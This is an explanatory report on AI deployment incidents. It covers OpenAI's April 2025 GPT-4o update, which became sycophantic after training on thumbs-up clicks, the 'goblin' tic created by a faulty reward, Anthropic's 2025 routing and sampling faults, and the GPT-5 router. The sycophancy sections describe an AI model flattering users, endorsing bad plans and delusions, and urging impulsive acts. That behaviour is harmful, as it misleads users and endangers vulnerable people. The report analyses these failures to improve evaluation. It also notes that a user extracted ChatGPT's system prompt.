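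It is also unclear how new the practice was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had collected the clicks for years but had apparently never used them this way before. But OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. OpenAI may have used the clicks earlier in another way, such as to select training examples.

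Memory may have increased the sycophancy for some users. OpenAI saw cases of this but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that this is hard to test in advance, because a tester would need invented users with realistic histories, and no set of them could cover everyone.

### What each release check found

The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

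In the spot checks, some internal experts said the behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never became a formal finding. But if the channel predated the launch, as the article implies, the company had a more specific warning than its post-mortem suggests.

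OpenAI does not report the update's results on its safety evaluations. These focused on direct harm by malicious users, and also tested answers about suicide and health. A user who asks in good faith for an opinion on a terrible plan falls outside that main focus. OpenAI also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track its overall progress.

The A/B test results were the strongest argument for launching. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and the few that scored best for intelligence and safety went to a small number of users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

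The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks and counted those clicks in the test, so the model was bound to do well on that measure. Return visits and side-by-side preferences are separate measures, but flattery could easily raise those too. The test confirmed that the training had worked, but it could not show whether OpenAI had trained for the right thing.

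OpenAI went with these numbers over the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but neither OpenAI nor the newspaper says who made the final decision. Lambert estimates that such a release involves hundreds of measured signals, and thinks researchers whose job is to improve measured scores will naturally trust those signals over a gut feeling.

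OpenAI had some reason not to block the update just because it felt slightly off to staff. People who work with one version of a model every day may dislike any change of tone, and a rule that stopped every update that felt slightly off might stop most of them. But OpenAI could have tested the staff's impression by giving the old and new versions a few hundred prompts where the honest answer is unwelcome. This would probably have settled the argument in a day or two.

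### From Thursday to Tuesday

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI has not published what share of them received the update at each step. OpenAI expected people to find the change subtle. Its release note, which BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* reproduces, lists "subtle changes to the way it responds" and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

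Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post by a user who had proposed selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift". OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

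By Saturday 26 April, The Decoder (2025) was reporting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, and had promised a fix. OpenAI says it monitored early use and internal signals for two days, and that the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. Altman had therefore publicly acknowledged the excessive praise about a day before the company, by its own account, was sure the update had failed.

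OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous weights on Monday. The full rollback took around 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI's first statement partly explains why the public hated a version that A/B testers had liked. The company said it had focused on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Compliments that are pleasant at first become irritating or worse with repetition. There may also be a social reason, since participants in an A/B test cannot easily find each other and compare answers, whereas after the full release thousands of people could post screenshots of the same gushing tone. The newspaper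 describes the angry users as the most vocal ones, so the average user may have kept liking the update until it was rolled back.

### The old prompt and the new one

OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's system prompt, so Willison's comparison depends on copies that elder_plinius, a user known for getting models to reveal their instructions, extracted before and after the patch.

The old prompt instructed ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during a conversation and to "match the user's vibe". The new prompt instructed it to engage "warmly yet honestly", be direct, and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". It also mentioned professionalism and OpenAI's values.

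The deleted instruction can't have been the whole cause of the flattery, because other observers told Willison that it was much older. People understandably suspected it, since it resembles the line about reflecting a post's tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour ten weeks later. It may still have made the retrained model worse, because an instruction to mirror the user could reinforce an existing tendency to seek approval. Running the new weights with and without the old line would show whether it did, but OpenAI has not published such a test.

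The company says the patch reduced "much of the negative impact" but gives no figure. It also doesn't say who reviewed the new wording or what tests it passed. Staff wrote and released the patch on a Sunday night, so it probably got much less scrutiny than the update whose effects it was meant to limit, even though it applied to the default model of a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### How much the fixes helped

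No independent test seems to have measured the patch by itself. It was the only fix in place for less than a day before OpenAI began changing the weights too. After the rollback, CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether the reporter was a god. The chatbot offered to explore the question philosophically, then added that no evidence supports the literal claim. That answer is reasonable, but it is a single example, and CNN gives no reply from the faulty version for comparison.

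The version that OpenAI restored, called GG internally and dating from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so than the one it replaced. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. In March, he and other executives had already received a wave of strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose.

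The two journalists found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The journalists don't attribute the crises to particular versions, but an update that was live for a few days in April can hardly explain crises that continued through the spring and summer.

In August, Spiral-Bench, a test by the developer Sam Paech, compared how models respond to delusional thinking. GPT-4o still acted as a "glazer", and The Decoder quotes it telling a simulated user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, scored highest with 87 points, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored lowest with 22.4.

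OpenAI had used training to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5. It took conversations resembling real use, scored the answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On its offline evaluation, where lower is better, OpenAI reports 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, 0.052 for the fast GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the reasoning model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. The good offline scores are partly to be expected, because OpenAI trained against a similar measure. The figures from real traffic are more convincing, although preliminary and OpenAI's own.

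*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in the ordinary chat interface. It also found that ChatGPT-5 pushed back more and flattered less, but ChatGPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Some users disliked the switch from GPT-4o so much that OpenAI soon brought it back as an option, and it stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### What OpenAI promised

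The post-mortem lists several process changes. There is evidence of some in public documents, mainly the system cards and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, but others concern internal decisions that outsiders can't observe.

| Promise of May 2025 | Public evidence since then |
|---|---|
| Approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and block launches over personality, reliability or hallucination, even if the A/B results are good | Little. Release notes list updates that shipped, so a blocked one would leave no trace |
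| In some cases, let volunteers try an update first in an "alpha" phase | None in the release notes from mid-May 2025 to August 2026 |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the decision | None that outsiders can check |
| Add sycophancy evaluations to the release process | Scores in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Partial |

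OpenAI has also expanded its testing beyond sycophancy. In October 2025 it published results for an updated GPT-5 model on new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. Research on emotional reliance had existed in April but was not part of the release process.

OpenAI's record on announcing changes is mixed. In June 2025 it warned that an update to ChatGPT's voice mode could cause unexpected variations in pitch and occasional sounds resembling advertisements. In January 2026 it announced a change to the system prompt that sets the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. But the notes for several later updates describe only improvements. On 10 January 2026, when OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two settings, it accidentally did the same to a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more careful answers. It restored the old level on 4 February and explained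 the mistake in a release note that day.

Monitoring after release worked better in at least one case. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. The company did not need a public outcry to prompt it, but software can count content flags much more easily than it can recognise insincere praise.

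In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Outsiders can't see how it now weighs its reward signals, but it still faces commercial pressure to favour short-term approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told employees the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

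### The goblins

OpenAI had also promised in its first statement to let users choose from several default personalities. One it later offered, called Nerdy, led to another fault learned in training, which the company tried to contain with a prompt.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began to look for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" rose 52%. This did not seem alarming, because the metaphors were harmless and no evaluation had got worse.

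Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and OpenAI investigated again. It found them concentrated among users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, whose system prompt included instructions to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

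The prompt explained only part of this, because mentions were rising from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its programming tool, to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

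OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop made this worse. The reward led the model to mention creatures more often, some of its answers became examples for later supervised training, and that training made the model even more likely to mention them. The training data for GPT-5.5 contained many such mentions. Further searches also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

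OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, which can't have taken much engineering effort. If its former users then saw goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. The remaining mentions came from the model's weights, so OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

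Employees noticed this as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the tool's prompt. Codex's instructions are public, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes the new one, an emphatic ban on mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI has not reported how well the ban works. For users who don't want it, OpenAI published a short command that deletes every line containing "goblins" from the instructions and starts Codex without those lines.

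### Holding down a trained habit with a prompt

In both cases, the main advantage of changing the prompt was speed. OpenAI could patch the flattery within hours of deciding that the update had failed, whereas the rollback took another day and the first main model trained specifically against sycophancy arrived more than three months later. GPT-5.5 had no good earlier version to return to, so the company could delay the model, release it with the goblin problem unfixed, or add a line to the prompt. Adding the line was a sensible choice for such a harmless fault.

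It is less certain how strongly a prompt can restrain a trained habit. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" than further training. But in a test from September 2026, *FIGS* (2026) compared eight models under a baseline prompt and under one that told them to prioritise accuracy, and every model was less sycophantic under the second. The failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%, a reduction of nearly nine tenths in each case. Most of the remaining failures were mild. However, these models are much newer than GPT-4o and probably better at following instructions, and none had just been withdrawn for excessive flattery, so the result doesn't show that the April 2025 patch worked equally well.

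In the same test, however, the accuracy prompt made the models paternalistic. They failed more often at what the paper calls calibrated validation, which roughly means supporting people when they have good reason to be supported. A different three-sentence accuracy prompt had this effect on three of the four assistants tested, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still had it on two. OpenAI's patch also combined warmth with a warning against flattery, but it is unknown whether the patch made ChatGPT colder towards people who needed encouragement.

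Another side effect of a prompt that makes a model less deferential to users may be that the model accepts good evidence less readily. A model should keep a correct answer when a user objects, but change a wrong one when a textbook or a tool result contradicts it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested four leading commercial models and two smaller open ones, with and without prompts against sycophancy. It found that the tendency to give in to users and the tendency to accept corrections from evidence rise and fall together, even though the prompts mentioned only the user. An engineer who measures only how often the model gives in to users would record this as a success.

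Measuring sycophancy also requires deciding which behaviors to test. *Syco-bench*, a public benchmark that tests models with and without their providers' system prompts, divides sycophancy into four parts, such as siding with the user in an argument and playing along with delusions. Scores on the four tests are only weakly related, so a system prompt line against flattery might reduce compliments but leave a model just as willing to agree with a user's delusion of having discovered a secret mathematics.

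A prompt can suppress mentions of goblins much more easily than it can suppress flattery. The forbidden words fit in one sentence, anyone can search for them, and a programmer loses almost nothing if the model never uses them. Flattery can't be reduced to a list of words, because the same praise can be deserved in one conversation and dangerous in another. An instruction can tell the model to be honest, but the model still has to judge what counts as honest praise, and training had damaged that judgement in the April 2025 model.

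A successful patch can also hide the fault from the people who still have to fix it. With the ban in place, counting mentions of goblins in Codex does little to show whether the next model's training has removed the habit. The ban also covers only Codex, and most developers who use GPT-5.5 through the API would not think to add one themselves. To find out whether the weights have improved, OpenAI has to test each new model with the line removed. Codex users can run the same test on GPT-5.5 with a command OpenAI has published.

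## Claude, August and September 2025: misrouted requests and serving faults

In August and early September 2025, Claude gave some users noticeably worse answers. Anthropic eventually traced the problem to three faults in the routing and serving stack, not to retraining or a new system prompt. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put out-of-place words in some answers, and the third sometimes excluded the most probable next word from selection. The faults overlapped, and Anthropic was still rolling out fixes in mid-September.

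When users complained in April 2024 that Claude 3 had got worse, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same unchanging file of weights and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote, in a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced. He may well have been right at the time. But identical weights only give equally good answers if the software running them works, and by 2025 Anthropic was often changing that software, which ran on three kinds of chip.

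### Short questions on long-context servers

On 12 August 2025, Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, from 200,000 tokens to one million (Willison, 2025, *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*). The company had set up separate servers for these long requests, and some short requests had already begun going to them by mistake on 5 August. Anthropic says this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

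On Friday 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers so that none gets overloaded. The change accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour of Sunday 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, twenty times the original share.

Anthropic has not explained why short requests got worse answers on the long-context servers. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumes that these servers ran a version of the model with somewhat different training. In that case, the routing fault gave people a different model under the same name. Users could not have distinguished this from another possibility, that the weights were the same but the servers handled word positions differently. Some methods of stretching a context window make a model slightly less accurate on short texts.

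The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a server had handled a request, follow-up requests were likely to go to the same server. Suppose 1,000 people each sent 20 messages during the worst hour, and 16% of the messages were misrouted. If the router chose a server independently for each message, 97% of people would have at least one message misrouted, but on average only about three of their 20. If the routing were perfectly sticky, 160 people would have all 20 messages misrouted and the other 840 would have none. The real system was somewhere between these extremes. One programmer could therefore have reported bad answers all afternoon while a colleague reported no problems, and both reports could have been accurate.

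About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Anthropic did not publish how many had long runs of bad answers. That number matters more because sticky routing could send many of a person's messages in a row to the wrong servers, which can disrupt their work far more than one misrouted message in a month.

The misrouting had little effect on people who used Claude through other companies' clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004% of requests. A developer with access to both Vertex AI and Anthropic's own API might have been able to show that the trouble was on Anthropic's side by sending the same few hundred prompts to each on 31 August.

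### Thai words in English answers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its API. It involved a speed optimisation that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belong in the context. Some people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The fault first came to light in Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. In a notice of 29 August, which IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) copied from the company's status page, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had performed worse on some requests from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. The problems included lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble with tools in Claude Code. Anthropic attributed them to a rollout of the inference stack, another name for the serving stack,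 and didn't mention foreign characters. But the dates match those it later gave for the corrupted output in Opus 4.1, so this was almost certainly the same fault.

Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the notice remarkable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. This time users were right, and quality had been degraded for 56.5 hours.

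After that, Anthropic slowly repaired the other affected models, one after another. It wrote on 29 August that it had also found the fault in Opus 4 and was still rolling that model back, although it later gave 28 August as the date the damage there ended. Sonnet 4 kept the faulty configuration until 2 September, five days after the rollback of Opus 4.1. Anthropic hasn't explained this gap. Its engineers may at first have thought the problem was specific to Opus. A list of every server that had received the new configuration would have led them to Sonnet 4 sooner.

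### How the likeliest word disappeared

The third fault was in the sampling code and had a history going back to the previous year. With top-p sampling, the code draws each token from a shortlist of the most probable tokens, whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. API users can also set the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the code should always pick the most probable token.

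In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. The cause was a mismatch in precision. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers to two or three significant digits, but the TPU's vector processors work natively with 32-bit numbers, which store about seven digits. The TPU compiler, XLA, could convert some operations to 32 bits for speed and leave others in bf16, because the setting that allows this, `xla_allow_excess_precision`, is on by default.

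In an invented example of why that matters, a parent has again asked about a dose of paracetamol, and the answer so far ends with "the dose depends on your son's".

| Next token | Probability in 32 bits | Rounded to 16 bits | Chance of being drawn if "weight" is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| weight | 0.4010 | 0.4004 | 0 |
| age | 0.4006 | 0.4004 | 0.669 |
| size | 0.1500 | 0.1504 | 0.250 |
| mood | 0.0484 | 0.0483 | 0.081 |

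In this range, the 16-bit format can only store multiples of 1/512, so "weight" and "age" both become 0.4004. This does little harm as long as every operation uses the same format. In 32 bits "weight" ranks first, and in 16 bits two words that were nearly equal anyway are tied. But suppose one operation has rounded "weight" to 0.4004 while another still has "age" at 0.4006. The program then treats "age" as more likely and, at temperature zero, picks it instead of "weight". In the real code, operations that were supposed to agree on the most likely token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed, and that token could drop out of consideration completely.

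The last column of the table shows what happens when the code samples at random and loses the top token. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.599, so the code in effect divides each by that number. "Age" becomes the most common continuation, and "mood" also becomes more likely. The answer still reads well, which is one reason such a fault is hard to spot. The fault does far more damage when one token is much more likely than the rest. If a closing bracket has a probability of 0.98 and the code loses it, every other token becomes fifty times as likely, and nearly all of them break the program.

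Anthropic added a workaround in December and kept looking for the cause. By 11 August 2025 an engineer had reproduced the mismatch in a few lines of code, and the compiler turned out to be behaving as designed. Anthropic then rewrote its sampling code to fix the precision problem and improve how it handled tokens near the top-p threshold. It deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August (its account gives both dates). The engineers also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

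There was a second bug underneath the first. Ranking a whole vocabulary is slow when the model runs on dozens of chips and each holds part of the list, so Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k. Exact top-k finds the *k* most probable tokens, while approximate top-k may miss a few of the lower-ranked ones. One method is to divide the tokens into groups and keep only the most probable token in each. If "weight" is the most probable token overall and "size" is in the same group, "size" is lost but "weight" is kept. The approximation should therefore never drop the most probable token.

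On the TPUs, the operation returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and certain model configurations. The December workaround, written for a different bug, had been hiding this one, which nobody knew about. Presumably it restored the missing token regardless of why it was missing. When the engineers removed the workaround, Claude Haiku 3.5 began losing its best candidates.

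The bug was hard to track down because it came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after, and on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. On an ordinary processor, the code gave correct results.

### Settings, software and ways back

The three faults came from different kinds of change, and Anthropic could not undo them all in the same way.

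| Fault | What went wrong | Models | How Anthropic undid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Software: a mistake in the routing logic, which a routine load-balancing change made much worse | Sonnet 4 | Corrected the logic, starting on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A setting: wrong configuration on TPU servers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rolled back, finishing on 2 September |
| Lost tokens | Software: new sampling code that exposed a compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rolled back from 4 September, then replaced approximate top-k |

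The corrupted output was the simplest case, because the previous configuration worked and restoring it was enough.

Rolling back the sampling code fixed the lost tokens only temporarily, because the old code worked by hiding the compiler bug. Anthropic rolled back Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports about Opus 3 had pointed to the same fault. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution. As a lasting repair, it switched to exact top-k, which by then no longer slowed the service much, and standardised more of the arithmetic on 32 bits. It also began working with the compiler's developers on the bug. The repair changed the product slightly, and Anthropic warned that the new code may include or exclude different tokens near the top-p threshold, so a few developers might want to adjust their top-p setting.

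Fixing the misrouting required new code because the faulty logic had been in place since 5 August. The fix reached Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September and was due to reach Bedrock by the 18th. Engineers could probably have removed most of the harm much earlier by reversing the load-balancing change of 29 August, which would have cut the share of requests misrouted from as much as 16% to about 0.8%. Anthropic's account mentions no such step, and for the first few days nobody there had connected the change to the harm.

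BoundaryML (2025) recommended rolling back at once and investigating later, and using feature flags, which turn a change on or off without a new deployment. With three faults at once, it's not obvious which change to roll back. If Anthropic had restored everything to its 24 August state on 30 August, as complaints were rising, it would have removed both TPU faults and the load-balancing change, leaving only the original 0.8%. Engineers would have lost a week of improvements and perhaps some capacity. That seems worthwhile in hindsight, although a company that did this every time users complained would rarely be able to release changes.

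### Why it took weeks

Some users reported problems in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. It began investigating in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The misrouting had started about three weeks earlier, and the first repair went out 30 days after it started. The configuration fault lasted eight days on Sonnet 4. The fault that lost tokens lasted about nine days on Haiku 3.5 and two and a half weeks on Opus 3.

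In its release process, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers try the model by hand, and deploys first to a small canary group. It hasn't published the size of that group, how long a change stays there, or who approved the August changes.

The evaluations were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Suppose a benchmark has the model fix a bug, then runs the program to check that it works. If Claude writes a stray Thai word in its explanation, or makes a syntax error and corrects it two steps later, it still passes, though a user watching the screen would notice both. A fault in 0.8% of requests is also too rare for a small test to pick up.

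The tests probably also ran under the wrong conditions. A benchmark that sends its questions straight to a chosen server bypasses the load balancer, so it can't detect misrouting. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, and a lightly loaded test server may never process batches of those sizes.

Privacy rules that most users would want to keep also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts when and how engineers can read people's conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not look at the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. The rules were less of an obstacle for some faults than for others. A program can count Thai characters in answers to English questions without an engineer reading them, and engineers could have found the misrouting from a log of request lengths and server types, which contains no conversation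 text.

Each fault affected different models on different platforms at different rates, so the reports together looked like random decline with no single cause. Anthropic had made diagnosis harder by deploying two faulty changes within about a day of each other and adjusting the load balancing four days later. Google advises running one canary at a time to avoid this situation.

Finally, Anthropic had no reliable way to connect complaints with recent changes. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change. The engineers knew about both but did not immediately connect them, because people don't expect a routine traffic adjustment to make a model worse at programming. A chart of complaints per hour with every deployment marked would have made the change an obvious possible cause.

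Mike Hearn, a software engineer whose comment appears in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests. The code that Anthropic published to demonstrate the compiler bug prints its results for a person to check. He also thought it odd that the company responded by relying even more on evaluations. His criticism has merit because a router and a top-k operation, unlike a prompt, have right answers. A test can send the router a request of 500 tokens and check which group of servers receives it, or give the top-k operation a list of numbers and check that it returns the largest. The routing test would very likely have caught the misrouting. A test for the compiler bug would have had to run on real TPUs, at many batch sizes and with the surrounding operations in place, because it would have passed on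 an ordinary processor.

Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered, in the same article, whether running Claude on three hardware platforms was worth the slower development and the harm to customers. Two of the faults arose only on TPUs, and each additional platform is another place where an optimisation can go wrong. But the misrouting could have happened with one kind of chip. Having several platforms also limits the damage, since a TPU fault doesn't affect requests that run on other hardware. Clive Chan of OpenAI was more sympathetic, observing that this kind of infrastructure is very hard.

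### Did Anthropic lower quality to save capacity?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly giving them a cheaper version of the model because it was short of computing power. They had some reason to suspect this. Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August, and the company tightened usage limits on Claude Code on 28 August.

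Some users blamed cost-cutting, which Anthropic denied: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." An earlier notice made the slightly different claim that it never does so intentionally. Efficiency played a part in all three faults. The faulty configuration involved a speed optimisation, approximate top-k was meant to save time, and load balancing exists to cope with load. In that sense, those users were close to the truth, but the evidence points to changes that were meant to leave quality unchanged and failed to do so.

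The details support Anthropic's explanation. A company trying to save money might use a smaller model or shorten thinking time, but neither would put Thai greetings into English answers. Sending short requests to servers built for million-token contexts is also an unlikely way to save money. The misrouting began on 5 August, more than three weeks before the new usage limits. This evidence doesn't rule out an additional, deliberate reduction in quality that Anthropic hasn't disclosed, but the three faults alone explain much of what people were complaining about.

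However, outsiders could not check this properly. On 9 September, a developer who had just read Anthropic's latest notice wrote in I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that if the usage limits had nothing to do with the decline, the company should prove it by publishing its change logs, routing percentages and exact rollout times. He was angry that Anthropic had said so little before the notice.

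That notice, *Model output quality* (2025), which Anthropic posted on its status page, left a lot out. It described two faults as resolved and said that the misrouting had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with more impact from 29 August. This may be fair as an average over the month, but the notice didn't mention that the share had reached 16%. The corrected routing also hadn't reached all of Anthropic's own servers yet. However, the developer was wrong to think that Anthropic considered Opus 4.1 unaffected. Anthropic had admitted on 29 August that the model had been worse for two and a half days, and said in the new notice that it was still looking into reports about the model.

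On 12 September, Anthropic added that one of the faults had also affected Opus 3, and on 17 September it published the full postmortem. The postmortem met part of the developer's demand, with dates for the main changes and routing percentages on several platforms, but it included no logs. It also gave no percentages for the corrupted output or the lost tokens, so nobody outside Anthropic knows how many answers those faults spoiled. Kellogg appreciated the detail but thought it was only the minimum and that users were owed more.

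### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic promised evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working version of a model from a broken one. This is a narrower and easier task than measuring how good a model is. If two servers are supposed to run the same model, engineers can send both the same prompts and compare their output probabilities without deciding which answer is better.

Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These tests go through the same routing as users' requests, so they may catch misrouting if they run often enough. With sticky routing, they also need to start many separate conversations, because a single long one may stay on a healthy server.

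To detect corrupted output, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The check should catch any recurrence of the Thai greetings, but it won't catch a wrong word written in the expected alphabet. The company also said it would build faster tools for investigating user feedback without weakening its privacy rules, and asked people to keep reporting bad answers through the `/bug` command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in the apps. User reports had helped it isolate the faults, and it did not expect automated tests to replace them.

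Anthropic did not promise in this list to release changes more slowly, use a larger canary group, lengthen the soak period or limit how many changes go out at once, even though overlapping changes had made the diagnosis much harder.

A later fault in the same part of the system was much easier to handle. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes a configuration mismatch between servers that made the load balancer distribute traffic unevenly on 12 and 13 January 2026. Some servers became overloaded, and users got errors for about two hours across two incidents. In the second, Anthropic reported a fix twelve minutes after its first public notice. Software can count the failed requests that overloaded servers produce, but the misrouted requests of August had all returned an answer. Faults that didn't make requests fail remained difficult to handle, and in April 2026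 Anthropic traced another month of complaints to three separate changes in Claude Code and related products.

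## ChatGPT, August to December 2025: automatic choice between models

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a pair of models with a router that chose between them for each request. The router failed on launch day, and OpenAI repaired it within about a day. OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users in December and for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026.

### How the router chose

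Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to pick one from a menu with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI told them they no longer needed to choose the "right" model.

The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. The router chose between them based partly on complexity, so it would normally send a request for a birthday message to the fast model and a request to find an error in a proof to the reasoning model. Including "think hard about this" in a prompt could send even a simple question to the reasoning model.

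OpenAI trained the router on when users switched models by hand, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. Few people switch by hand, so the first signal is sparse. Preference can reward bad responses, as it did in April, when training on thumbs-up clicks helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Correctness is the best guide to whether reasoning helped, but it is hard to measure for questions without a checkable answer. OpenAI has not published how much each signal counts, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a newsletter report on the launch, lists the router's architecture among the details the company did not disclose.

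Sam Altman has referred to the router's "decision boundary", the line between requests that go to the fast model and those that go to the reasoning model. A simple router might score each request from 0 to 1 on how much reasoning it needs, and send everything above a threshold to the reasoning model. The threshold is then the boundary, and moving it means changing one number.

In an invented example, 1,000 people each ask one question. The fast model takes 3 seconds and one unit of computing per answer, and the reasoning model takes 40 seconds and eight units. The two models do equally well on easy questions but not on hard ones.

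| Router's score | Questions | Good answers from the fast model | Good answers from the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 600 | 588 | 588 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 200 | 180 | 190 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 150 | 105 | 135 |
| Above 0.75 | 50 | 20 | 40 |
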